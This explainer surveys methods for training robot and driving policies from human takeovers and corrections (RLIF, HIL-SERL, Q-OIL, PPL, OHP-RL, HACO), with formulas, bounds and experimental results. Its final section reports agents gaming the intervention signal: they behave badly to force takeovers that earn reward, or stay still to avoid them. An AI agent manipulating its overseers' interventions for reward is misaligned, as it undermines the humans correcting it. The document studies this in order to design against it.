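For larger experiments, Luo and colleagues built a simulated supervisor with two separate parts, which can differ greatly in quality. A policy $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ supplies the corrections, and a reference value function $Q_{\text{ref}}$ judges the agent:

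$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s, \pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta \\ 1 - \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The supervisor compares the value of the agent's action with that of its own and tolerates a shortfall of up to $\delta$. In practice, Luo and colleagues used a relative threshold, under which the agent makes a mistake if its action is worth less than 97% of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's action is worth 10, an agent's action worth 9.6 is a mistake and one worth 9.8 is acceptable. They set $\beta$ to 0.95, so the supervisor overlooks 5% of mistakes and interrupts 5% of acceptable steps. Even a faultless run of 40 steps would therefore have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. But false alarms are equally likely on every acceptable step, so they don't favour one acceptable action over another.

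Luo and colleagues also derived a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let $V$ be the value of a policy averaged over starting states, with $V^*$ for the best policy, $V_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy behind the supervisor's judgements and $V_{\text{exp}}$ for the policy behind its corrections. Then

$$V^* - V_{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\{V^* - V_{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V_{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

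$$V^* - V_{\text{DAgger}} \le V^* - V_{\text{exp}} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For DAgger, $\epsilon$ is how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert. For RLIF, $\epsilon$ is how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert or with the reference policy, whichever is more frequent. Suppose the best policy scores 100, the reference 95 and the expert 85, and the last term is 5 in both cases. RLIF can then fall at most 10 points short of the best policy, and DAgger at most 20.

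Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but they compare two upper bounds, and $\epsilon$ can be larger for RLIF. Their proof also places the learned policy within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both the expert and the reference, so the expert and the reference can differ by at most twice that amount. If the expert scored 20 and the reference 100, $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ would have to be at least 40, and the theorem would guarantee RLIF a score of no more than 60. The evidence that RLIF can learn well from a poor expert therefore comes mainly from experiments.

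### RLIF's results depend on the judge

Luo and colleagues compared three levels of expert on walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk forward. A score of 100 matches a very good reference policy. "Value-based" takeovers follow the supervisor model above, and "random" takeovers happen at arbitrary moments.

| Expert's level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
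|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| About 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| About 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With value-based takeovers, RLIF did about as well with the worst expert as with the best. HG-DAgger scored 12, below the 44 that behaviour cloning reached without any corrections, so copying the worst expert made the policy worse. The pattern was similar on a simulated hopping robot with a 15% expert, where the scores were 108, 75 and 25. In a harder task, a robotic hand with 24 controllable joints had to turn a pen to a target position, and a 10% expert gave success rates of 64%, 28% and 29%.

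For the score of 103, only the supervisor's corrections came from a 20% policy. Its decisions about when to intervene came from the best value function that Luo and colleagues tested, so the score doesn't show that a 20% supervisor is good enough. The score fell to 67 with a value function based on a 60% policy and to 34 with one based on a 10% policy. HG-DAgger's supervisor didn't use a value function and took over when the expert's action differed from the agent's by more than a threshold, whether or not the difference mattered.

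The agent also began with ten demonstrations from an expert dataset on walker2d and 50 on the hopping robot. These may explain why random takeovers still produced a score of 75 there. Random takeovers penalise only the agent's own steps, not the demonstrations, so they probably push the policy towards the demonstrated behaviour. The reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered. With IQL instead of RLPD, the walker2d score with the 20% expert was 47.

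Luo and colleagues then tried RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm that received ten commands a second. One task was to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using only camera images. The other was to hook a folded cloth and pull it open, for which a reward would be hard to program. Training for each task began with five imperfect demonstrations. The peg policy reached 100% success after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, and the cloth policy reached 95% after seven rounds. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

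These tests, in which each attempt lasted at most five seconds, show that a person's takeovers can be informative enough for short tasks. A slow reaction does limited damage. If a person intervenes two seconds after a mistake, the −1 reward comes 19 steps after it and the mistake is still worth about −0.83. Takeovers that have little to do with the quality of particular actions are a bigger problem. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had real people supervise two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn either within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

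### HIL-SERL: corrections plus a task reward

Jianlan Luo's next system kept the takeovers but brought back the task reward. In HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), described by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a takeover carries no reward of its own. It simply adds useful experience to the data. The process has four steps:

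1. The operator steers the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes, recording roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. A classifier learns from these to recognise success in the camera images.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a *demonstration buffer*.
3. The robot practises. The classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 at every other step, while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.
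4. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, and the corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer.

Storing corrections in both buffers gives them extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps, including corrections, and the other buffer holds 20,000, a correction appears in training nearly eight times as often as an ordinary robot step. Sirius also gives corrections more weight, but it trains its policy to imitate them, whereas HIL-SERL uses a critic to estimate how good they were.

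From step 16 of the can episode, the arm could have finished the task in 12 steps by going straight. With the detour and the rescue, it took 25. If the policy has learned both routes and the discount factor is 0.97, which Luo and colleagues used for several tasks, going straight is worth $0.97^{11} \approx 0.72$ and veering off is worth $0.97^{24} \approx 0.48$. The policy will therefore prefer the direct route even though both end in success, and nobody has to label the mistake. For the same reason, it can learn to work faster than the person who corrected it.

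Luo and colleagues tested the system on assembly jobs, on passing an object between two arms and on two fast movements, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. They trained HG-DAgger for the same number of episodes with a similar number of takeovers. The figures below are for four of the assembly tasks, each tested 100 times:

| Task | HIL-SERL training | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
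|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Threading a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours to train. The imitation figures for flipping and Jenga come from plain behaviour cloning, with 200 demonstrations for flipping and 50 for Jenga, because the movements are too fast for a person to take over usefully. HIL-SERL learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations and no corrections.

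Luo and colleagues also trained the robot without corrections, giving it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. Success fell from 100% to 48% at inserting the memory card and to zero with the dashboard panel, but the robot still flipped the object every time. So the corrections helped most where the robot had to keep adjusting its movements to what it saw and felt. A demonstration of a successful insertion doesn't show what to do when the card is tilted in the gripper. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot learned none of the three tasks.

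### A harder test for HIL-SERL

The starting positions in these tests varied by only a few centimetres, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method in unstructured surroundings. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, later compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger and their own method, SiLRI, in a larger workspace. Objects could be up to 30 cm away along each axis, and the arm could rotate freely. They then tested the policies without human help, 15 times per task:

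| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 53% | 27% | 67% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% |
| Hanging up a decorative knot | 53% | 0% | 100% |

HIL-SERL did no better than imitation on any of these tasks. HG-DAgger also led during the first ten minutes of training, which surprised Zhao and colleagues. They attribute this to the larger space, which a reinforcement learning agent must explore before its value estimates become useful, whereas a cloned policy already moves in roughly the right direction.

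The comparison doesn't overturn the 2024 results. Training lasted 40 to 65 minutes, less than HIL-SERL received for most of its original tasks, and longer training might have closed the gap. HIL-SERL also did better when Zhao and colleagues moved the bin as the arm approached it. Its success fell to 33%, while HG-DAgger's fell from 93% to 7%. But the comparison does show that HIL-SERL's large advantage over imitation depends on keeping the search small enough or allowing enough time for it.

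### How operators should time their takeovers

HIL-SERL's critic can in principle learn from any takeover, but operators still have to be careful about when they step in. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They also warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training. A likely reason is that such takeovers fill the data with states close to a reward before the policy can get from them to the reward by itself.

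Yet Luo and colleagues report that their own operators' takeovers were long and sparse while the policy was immature, and became shorter as it improved. The HIL-SERL project page recommends frequent takeovers at first, to show the robot solutions from different states and to prevent undesirable behaviour. The advice seems to be that long takeovers are acceptable at the start if they don't become a habit, though neither source gives a limit.

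Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source machine-learning software, gives somewhat different advice in its guide to HIL-SERL. It calls learning "very sensitive to the intervention strategy" and expects users to need a few runs before they can intervene well. It advises them to let the policy explore for a few episodes before stepping in, and to avoid long takeovers. Once the robot begins to succeed, a quick action such as closing the gripper may be enough. The share of human-controlled steps should fall gradually during training.

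Zhao and colleagues went further and wrote a procedure for their operators:

1. Take full control for the first three to five episodes and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, don't intervene. Let it explore until the episode runs out of time.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, take over in the next episode at the point where the deviation begins.
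4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They developed the procedure because the timing of interventions had strongly affected training, particularly with HIL-SERL. In their experience, stepping in at every small mistake makes the policy depend too much on help. The robot has to try other actions and see what happens, which it can't do if a person always prevents failure. They admit that operators can't follow the rules strictly during a run.

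Hugging Face and Zhao and colleagues disagree about how to handle the first few episodes, and neither presents an experiment comparing their approaches. Their agreement on later training is more useful. Both prefer occasional correction to constant supervision, which partly conflicts with the safety argument for takeovers. Letting a robot arm wander until the episode times out is reasonable if a controller limits its force and keeps it inside a fixed box, but a driver can't let a car wander on a public road.

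The procedure would also make RLIF's data misleading. RLIF gives a reward of 0 to every step that doesn't lead to a takeover, so an operator who saw the arm go badly wrong and deliberately waited would be marking the mistake as acceptable. PVP would also wrongly treat the lack of a takeover as approval. HIL-SERL can tolerate the waiting because its success classifier still gives the failed episode no reward.

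### Q-OIL: a bonus that must not spread

When only success is rewarded, the robot receives no reward until it first succeeds, so the critic has little basis for preferring one early action to another. Q-OIL, developed by Teegavarapu and colleagues, addresses this by giving a bonus $b$ for every step the person controls. The method assumes that the correction is usually a good direction to explore, but not necessarily the best action.

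The obvious way to do this is to add the bonus to the reward and train one critic as usual. But TD learning would then carry the bonus back to the steps that caused the takeover. In the can episode, with a bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99, which are Q-OIL's usual settings, the eight human steps are together worth about 0.19 extra at step 26. About 0.17 of that reaches step 16. If the policy has learned both the direct route and the rescue, its options at step 16 have these values:

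| Action at step 16 | Success reward only | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veer off and recover as the person did | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Go straight to the shelf | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With one critic, the mistake looks better than the correct action because it leads to a takeover. Any bonus above about 0.016 would have this effect here.

Q-OIL avoids the problem with two critics. The *task critic* $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns only from the success reward, by ordinary TD learning:

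$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The *optimistic critic* $Q_{\text{opt}}$ adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,g + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The arrows mean that training moves the value on the left towards the one on the right, $a'$ is the policy's own choice in the next state, and $g$ is 1 if the person was in control. The policy follows the optimistic critic. At step 26, backing away from the door gets an extra 0.025, so the policy is more likely to try it. The update at step 25 uses the task critic's estimate for step 26, which contains no bonus, so none of the bonus passes back to the mistake.

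The policy's loss also includes a behaviour cloning term on the corrections, with a weight of about 0.1. Early in training, even an imperfect correction gives a better direction than random movement.

Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade on its own, because people take over less as the robot improves and human steps become a smaller share of the data. If a person controls 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 90,000, the share falls from 20% to 2%. The fading may be uneven, though. When the robot repeats the person's action in the same state, it receives no bonus, and those steps dilute the bonus recorded for the person. If only the person ever took that action in that state, the recorded bonus stays at full strength. The remaining distortion should be small, since the bonus is 0.025 and the success reward is 1.

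### Testing the separate critics

In Teegavarapu and colleagues' 20-by-20 grid world, an agent had to travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal while a noisy expert sometimes took over. With one critic, the leaked bonus left values that no longer pointed towards the goal, and the agent got stuck. When the agent had two critics instead, the values rose steadily along the route and it reached the goal.

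The same thing happened on simulated robot arms when Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 with a simulated supervisor. Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. When they set the bonus to zero, Q-OIL became BC+RL, an existing method that combines reinforcement learning with cloning of the corrections. This makes BC+RL the most useful comparison, because any difference in results should come from the bonus.

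They made that comparison on a robot with two arms. Its starting policy was a vision-language-action model that they had trained further on 25 demonstrations and then frozen. A small second network learned to adjust the model's movements:

$$a = a_{\text{model}} + \eta\, a_{\text{adjustment}}$$

where $\eta$ limits the size of the adjustment. The large model kept its existing skills, and the two methods trained only the small network. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch the side pocket of a backpack and push the bottle in. In the other, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack, pass it between its arms and pour at least half the beans into a beaker.

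| | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle in backpack: success | 0% | 50% |
| Bottle in backpack: steps under human control in training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Coffee beans: success | 30% | 70% |
| Coffee beans: steps under human control in training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods greatly improved performance on the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or passing the tube. Their results differed on the harder second part. Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect that the bonus led the robot to explore around people's corrections there.

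In the backpack task, each method had 30 attempts, with 15 successes against none, a gap too large to attribute to luck in the final tests. But the training report covers one run per method, with 17 takeovers for Q-OIL and 36 for BC+RL, so chance events during training could also have affected the outcome. The coffee result is weaker because it comes from ten attempts per method, and two equally good policies would differ by that much nearly one time in five. On three single-arm tasks, Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort, but one person supervised all the training.

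### What the person has to get right

RLIF requires the least skill in making corrections and the most judgement about when to take over. The person's corrections can be poor, but they must take over after bad actions more often than after good ones. If they step in at the wrong moments, there is no other reward to outweigh the error, as the experiments with weaker reference value functions showed.

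HIL-SERL moves much of that burden to the success classifier, which then has to be very accurate. Its classifiers were generally right on more than 95% of test images, but that may not be enough for a robot that checks for success ten times a second. If a classifier had an independent 5% chance of a false positive at each step, it would wrongly report success in nearly every 100-step episode. Real errors cluster in states that look like success, so they are not independent, but a learning robot can find those states and keep returning to them. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples where necessary. Zhao and colleagues kept correcting the classifier during training, using errors that the operator marked with a foot pedal. Operators may therefore have to monitor the reward, even though they no longer have to time every takeover perfectly.

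Q-OIL also needs a success signal, but it is designed for corrections that are only roughly helpful. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors of different skill. When the supervisor's own policy always succeeded, most methods learned well, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the supervisor's policy succeeded in only 42% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task. Its performance still depended on the quality of the corrections, but less than the other methods' performance did. RLIF's weakest experts were worse than these supervisors, although an excellent judge decided when they took over.

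Adding a cloning term can make a method depend on good corrections again. Zhao and colleagues designed SiLRI to give cloning more weight in states where people's actions are consistent and less where they vary. When they fixed the weight at 0.5 in the bin task, the robot learned just as quickly at first, but its success rate later dropped as more imperfect corrections arrived. Q-OIL's weight is also fixed, but it is much smaller and the two losses are on different scales, so the same decline need not occur. A long run with an unskilled operator would test this.

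## Turning one takeover into many preferences

Corrections don't have to be as good for comparison as they do for cloning. The person's action only has to be better than the one the policy would have taken, so even a clumsy correction can give a true label. Every step of a takeover provides such a comparison. In October 2025, Cai and colleagues built Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) on this idea. PPL gets several preference pairs from each human-controlled step by forecasting where the agent was heading.

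### Forecasting the mistake

A takeover log leaves out the states that the policy's own actions would have led to, and early takeovers make this gap wider. A driver who steers around a parked car in good time never lets the agent get close to it, so the data contain no examples of what to do there. PPL fills the gap with predicted states. Training proceeds in stretches of ten steps, which last about a second in the driving task:

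1. The policy proposes an action, and a forecasting model works out where the agent would be after each of the next ten steps if it kept repeating that action.
2. The person sees the forecast path on the screen and decides whether to take over.
3. At each step of a takeover, the software records the person's action $a^h$ and the policy's action $a^\pi$, and forecasts the next $L$ states under $a^\pi$.
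4. It stores a preference for $a^h$ over $a^\pi$ in the current state and in each of the $L$ forecast states.

Each human-controlled step therefore yields $L + 1$ pairs. With $L = 5$, that is six pairs per step and 60 for a full ten-step takeover. The eight-step takeover in the can episode would yield 48 pairs, whereas PVP gets 16 value labels from it.

The policy trains on the sum of two losses:

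$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(a^h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \ln \pi(a^\pi \mid \tilde s)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_h}\Big[\ln \pi(a^h \mid s)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\tilde s$ is a current or forecast state, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to single actions, and it needs neither a reward model nor a critic. The second term is behaviour cloning on the states where the person actually acted. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.2 and its own action 0.6, the first term is 0.75. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.64. The first term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can fall even while both actions become less likely. The cloning term guards against that.

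### One correction for several states

The person chooses $a^h$ in the current state, but PPL also applies it to forecast states that nobody has reached. Suppose the supervisor in the can episode takes over at step 16 and moves the arm right to keep it on course. In the next few forecast states, moving right is still better than veering left. A few steps later, the forecast has the arm against the door, where it should back away instead of moving right.

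If $L$ is too small, the dangerous states stay out of the training data. If it is too large, many of the labels are wrong. Cai and colleagues proved a bound that contains both problems:

$$V_{\text{human}} - V_{\text{PPL}} \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(2\,\delta_{\text{dist}} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta M^2}{8} + \frac{E}{2\beta}}\right), \qquad E = \epsilon + 4\,\delta_{\text{pref}}\,(\ln 2 + \beta M)$$

The left side is the gap between the total reward the person would earn and the total the trained policy earns. Three errors determine the bound:

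- *State mismatch*, $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits by itself.
- *Label error*, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, measures how far the stored pairs differ from the pairs that would result if the person and the policy each chose afresh in every forecast state.
- *Optimisation error*, $\epsilon$, is the preference loss of the trained policy minus that of the person's own policy.

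The constants $U$ and $M$ cap how much two actions in the same state can differ in value and in log-probability. A larger $L$ reduces the state mismatch but increases the label error. The bound explains this trade-off but is too loose to predict performance. With $\beta = 0.1$, a label error of just over 7% makes the right side exceed $U/(1-\gamma)$, the largest gap the assumptions allow.

$L$ had to be chosen by experiment. In MetaDrive, success rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. Four steps is 0.4 seconds, less than half of the forecast the driver sees. With $L$ from 3 to 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

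### PPL against PVP

Cai and colleagues tested PPL with real people in MetaDrive. They also used trained neural networks as simulated supervisors in MetaDrive and in two robot-arm tasks from the simulator Robosuite: wiping marks off a whiteboard and fitting a metal ring over a peg.

| Task and supervisor | PPL: success | PVP: success | IWR: success | EIL: success | PPL: supervisor's steps / all steps | PVP: supervisor's steps / all steps |
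|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, people | 76% | 46% | 23% | 1% | 2,900 / 10,000 | 4,900 / 10,000 |
| MetaDrive, simulated | 80% | 56% | 33% | 11% | 1,200 / 6,000 | 2,500 / 10,000 |
| Whiteboard, simulated | 80% | 58% | 51% | 53% | 200 / 2,000 | 2,300 / 4,000 |
| Ring, simulated | 51% | 35% | 29% | 25% | 48,000 / 200,000 | 49,000 / 200,000 |

PPL came close to its simulated supervisors, which succeeded in 83%, 84% and 60% of attempts. But the driving figures come from an early stage of training. In its own MetaDrive experiments, PVP reached 85.7% with 14,600 human steps, about three times as many as in this comparison. The comparison therefore shows that PPL learns faster, but not whether it performs better after longer training.

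For every method, the simulated driver took over whenever the forecast contained a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving. Taking over before the mistake puts EIL at a disadvantage, because most of the steps it then marks as bad are good. The human supervisors were five students with driving licences and gaming experience, who practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. Cai and colleagues argue that the forecast also makes supervision less tiring, but they measured effort by counting human-controlled steps, which doesn't capture the strain of watching.

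They then changed one part of PPL at a time, using the simulated driver and 10,000 steps:

| Version of PPL | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81% |
| Forecast from a simple model of the car's motion | 78% |
| Cloning loss only | 42% |
| Random action in place of the rejected one | 38% |
| Corrections cloned in the forecast states | 36% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |

Cloning the reused corrections at the forecast states worked no better than ignoring those states, but training the agent to prefer the corrections to its own actions nearly doubled the success rate. A correction from half a second earlier is evidently a poor action to copy, but it is usually still better than the agent's mistaken action.

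The forecast can be crude. Cai and colleagues normally made it by running the simulator ahead, but when they used a simple model that treated all other traffic as stationary, performance fell by only three percentage points. PPL also kept its lead in MetaDrive and the whiteboard task when they added random errors of up to a quarter of the predicted state's size. These tests all took place in simulation, and the path of a car over one second is easier to predict than that of a can sliding against a cupboard door.

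### Comparing both actions from the same state

PPL reuses corrections because a person can't act in a forecast state. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, identified a related obstacle on real robots, where the arm can't return to exactly the same situation to try the alternative action. They therefore labelled single actions instead of pairs, marking the robot's last ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and everything else as desirable. On four simulated tasks, this raised a vision-language-action model's average success from 40.5% to 48%, while cloning with Sirius's weights gave 39.5%.

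However, the robot doesn't have to carry out both actions in a pair. PHIL, the method in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives the operator a headset that draws the next 1.5 seconds of the gripper's planned path in the real workspace. During a takeover, the policy keeps producing a new 30-step plan every ten steps. The software pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot actually performs from that moment. Both start from the same physical state, so PHIL doesn't need to reuse a correction in other states. It also leaves out the last plan the operator saw before letting go, because the operator presumably found it acceptable. PPL, by contrast, treats the policy's action as rejected at every step of a takeover.

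With five episodes of corrections per condition on a real arm, PHIL's average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a pretrained vision-language-action model, the rates were 76.9% for PHIL and 57.8% for HG-DAgger.

In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used shorter pairs of ten steps, or a third of a second, to train a network that scores actions. The robot's original policy stays fixed, and the scores nudge its actions while it works. Across four plug-insertion tasks with 50 attempts each, success rose from 69% to 90.5%, compared with 84.5% from cloning the same takeovers. When the researchers reversed preference labels at random, success fell to 63.5%, below the original policy's 69%. They warn that longer windows may give noisier comparisons, because the person keeps reacting to what happens while the robot's plan depends only on what it saw at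 the start.

### OHP-RL: preferences alongside a task reward

PPL has no task reward, so it can't discover that a correction was worse than the policy's own action. The method in *OHP-RL* (May 2026) can, because it combines preferences with ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot gets a reward of 1 for success, and the critic learns from every executed action, including the person's. At each overridden step, the software also stores the policy's rejected action. An additional loss then guides the policy in those states:

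$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[w(s)\big(\lVert \tilde a - a^h \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a^\pi \rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde a$ is an action drawn from the current policy, and $w(s)$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy moves towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. Suppose the person moved the gripper 1 cm to the right when the policy would have moved it 1 cm to the left. Before weighting, staying still gives a loss of $1 - 1 = 0$, and copying the person gives $0 - 2 = -2$. Moving 3 cm to the right also gives $2 - 4 = -2$. The preference loss sets the direction and the critic determines how far past 1 cm the policy moves, whereas cloning would penalise any departure from 1 cm.

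The weight should be high where the person knows better. Its target in takeover states is

$$w_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a^h) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$$

If the critic values the person's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.3, the target for the weight on human guidance is 0.62. With a single success reward, action values lie roughly between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The target therefore falls but stays above zero even when the critic rates the policy's action clearly higher. In states where the robot acts alone, training pulls the weight towards zero.

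The experiments used a real robot arm on three tasks: pressing a bell from above without tipping it over, pushing a ball to a goal, and moving a soft sandbag.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Adapted PVP | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push ball | 26% | 36% | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| Move sandbag | 12% | 16% | 34% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only with the ball. The PVP result is weak evidence about the original method, because the researchers labelled only the first step of each takeover and gave it a value of 0.1 instead of 1.

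A further test with the sandbag gives better evidence for using comparisons. The operators stopped guiding the arm towards the goal and only moved it out of danger. SiLRI, which partly clones corrections, fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL fell from 68% to 52%. Preferences alone were not enough, since success at pressing the bell dropped from 100% to 34% without the task reward. A fixed weight of 0.5 gave 76%. Replacing the critic-based target with a constant 0.5 still gave 100%, so the target mainly helped there by reducing the time per press from 3.0 seconds to 2.4.

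### Before the mistake or after it

PPL relies on people stepping in before a failure and gives them a forecast to help. OHP-RL's operators have no forecast and override the robot when its behaviour already looks undesirable, for example when the gripper drifts towards the side of the bell. The resulting preference applies only to the state in which they act, not to earlier steps. At step 26 of the can episode, OHP-RL would learn that backing away is better than pushing against the door, but its critic would have to learn from the success reward that veering off at step 16 was a mistake.

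A takeover at step 26 would be less useful to PPL. All its forecasts would start with the arm already against the door, and without a reward PPL has no other way to find the earlier error. Both methods also need the person's action to be better than the policy's, which isn't guaranteed. In recordings of real supervisors, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers did not consistently bring the robot closer to success.

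PHIL's experiments tested the timing directly. Operators corrected the robot either with the preview or by watching it in the ordinary way, and Jiang and colleagues trained on each set of takeovers with both cloning and the preference loss. Averaged over four tasks, with 25 attempts at each, success was:

| Takeovers | Cloning | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
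| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

The preference loss beat cloning only when all the takeovers came from operators with a preview. It collapsed on the mixture, which is worrying because supervisors with a preview will still sometimes react late. The cause is unclear, and each result depends on a single set of five correction episodes per task.

Another option is to accept late takeovers and record how late they were. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) asked supervisors to rate each takeover on a four-point scale, from a response to a minor slip to one that came too late to prevent a crash. Their method treats a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover as worse than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as strict during the stretch without a takeover. In a simulated motorway task with human supervision, the trained policy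 crashed or left the road in 34% of attempts, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Some of that gain came from extra unsupervised driving, and the rate was 50% without it. The ratings also contributed. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the level of delay they had told supervisors to aim for, the rate rose to 58%.

The steps before a takeover can also supply pairs without any rating. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) assumed that each step leading up to a takeover is worse than the one before, and tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people. The learned values helped predict when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Under this assumption, the good approach in steps 1 to 15 of the can episode would wrongly count as a steady decline. A version in which value first rises and then falls would fit that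 episode better, but its prediction error was larger, at about 1.1 seconds. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used either version to train a robot's policy.

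## Whether the agent learns to seek or avoid takeovers

An agent that learns from takeovers can also learn to influence how often they happen. Depending on the learning rule, training may push it to cause takeovers, to prevent them, or to act as if they didn't exist.

Peng and colleagues ran into this problem before they chose PVP's value labels. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a reward of +1 for every step the person controlled. The policy failed to learn the task however much the person helped, because it could collect the most reward by behaving badly and forcing the person to take over.

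They published no figures, but the can episode shows how strong the incentive is. With a discount factor of 0.99, veering off at step 16 is worth about 7.0 because of the eight human steps that follow, while going straight to the shelf is worth 0 because nobody takes over. Q-OIL's bonus can propagate back to a mistake in the same way, but it also has a success reward, which favours the direct route.

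### HACO puts a cost on takeovers

PVP's predecessor, HACO, already had a counterweight. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a driving policy to maximise

$$Q(s,a^\pi) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q_{\text{int}}(s,a^\pi)$$

Here $Q$ is a proxy value like PVP's, but without the limits of +1 and −1. The middle term is a bonus for varied actions. The last term, $Q_{\text{int}}$, is the total cost of takeovers that the agent can expect from this point on. The first step of each takeover costs

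$$C = 1 - \frac{a^\pi \cdot a^h}{\lVert a^\pi \rVert\,\lVert a^h \rVert}$$

and the later steps cost nothing. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the cost runs from 0, when they point the same way, to 2, when they are opposite. If the policy was accelerating straight ahead and the person brakes, the cost is 2. If the policy had already begun to brake, the cost is 0. Li and colleagues wanted this leniency because people react late, and by the time they take over, the agent may already be doing the right thing. But the formula ignores the size of the actions, so braking far too gently also costs nothing.

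HACO trained in MetaDrive for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, with a person at a steering wheel who controlled about 8,300 of those steps. The trained policy then reached its destination in 83% of attempts on unfamiliar roads. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent did about as well after a million steps, but it had roughly 2,770 crashes and other safety violations during training, compared with HACO's 30.

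Changing the cost made the method fail in opposite ways:

- *With no cost on takeovers*, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. This forced the person to take over during training and took the car off the road in tests.
- *With a fixed cost of 1 per takeover*, the car stayed where it started. Li and colleagues blame badly timed takeovers, which penalised correct driving and left the agent unable to work out how to drive.

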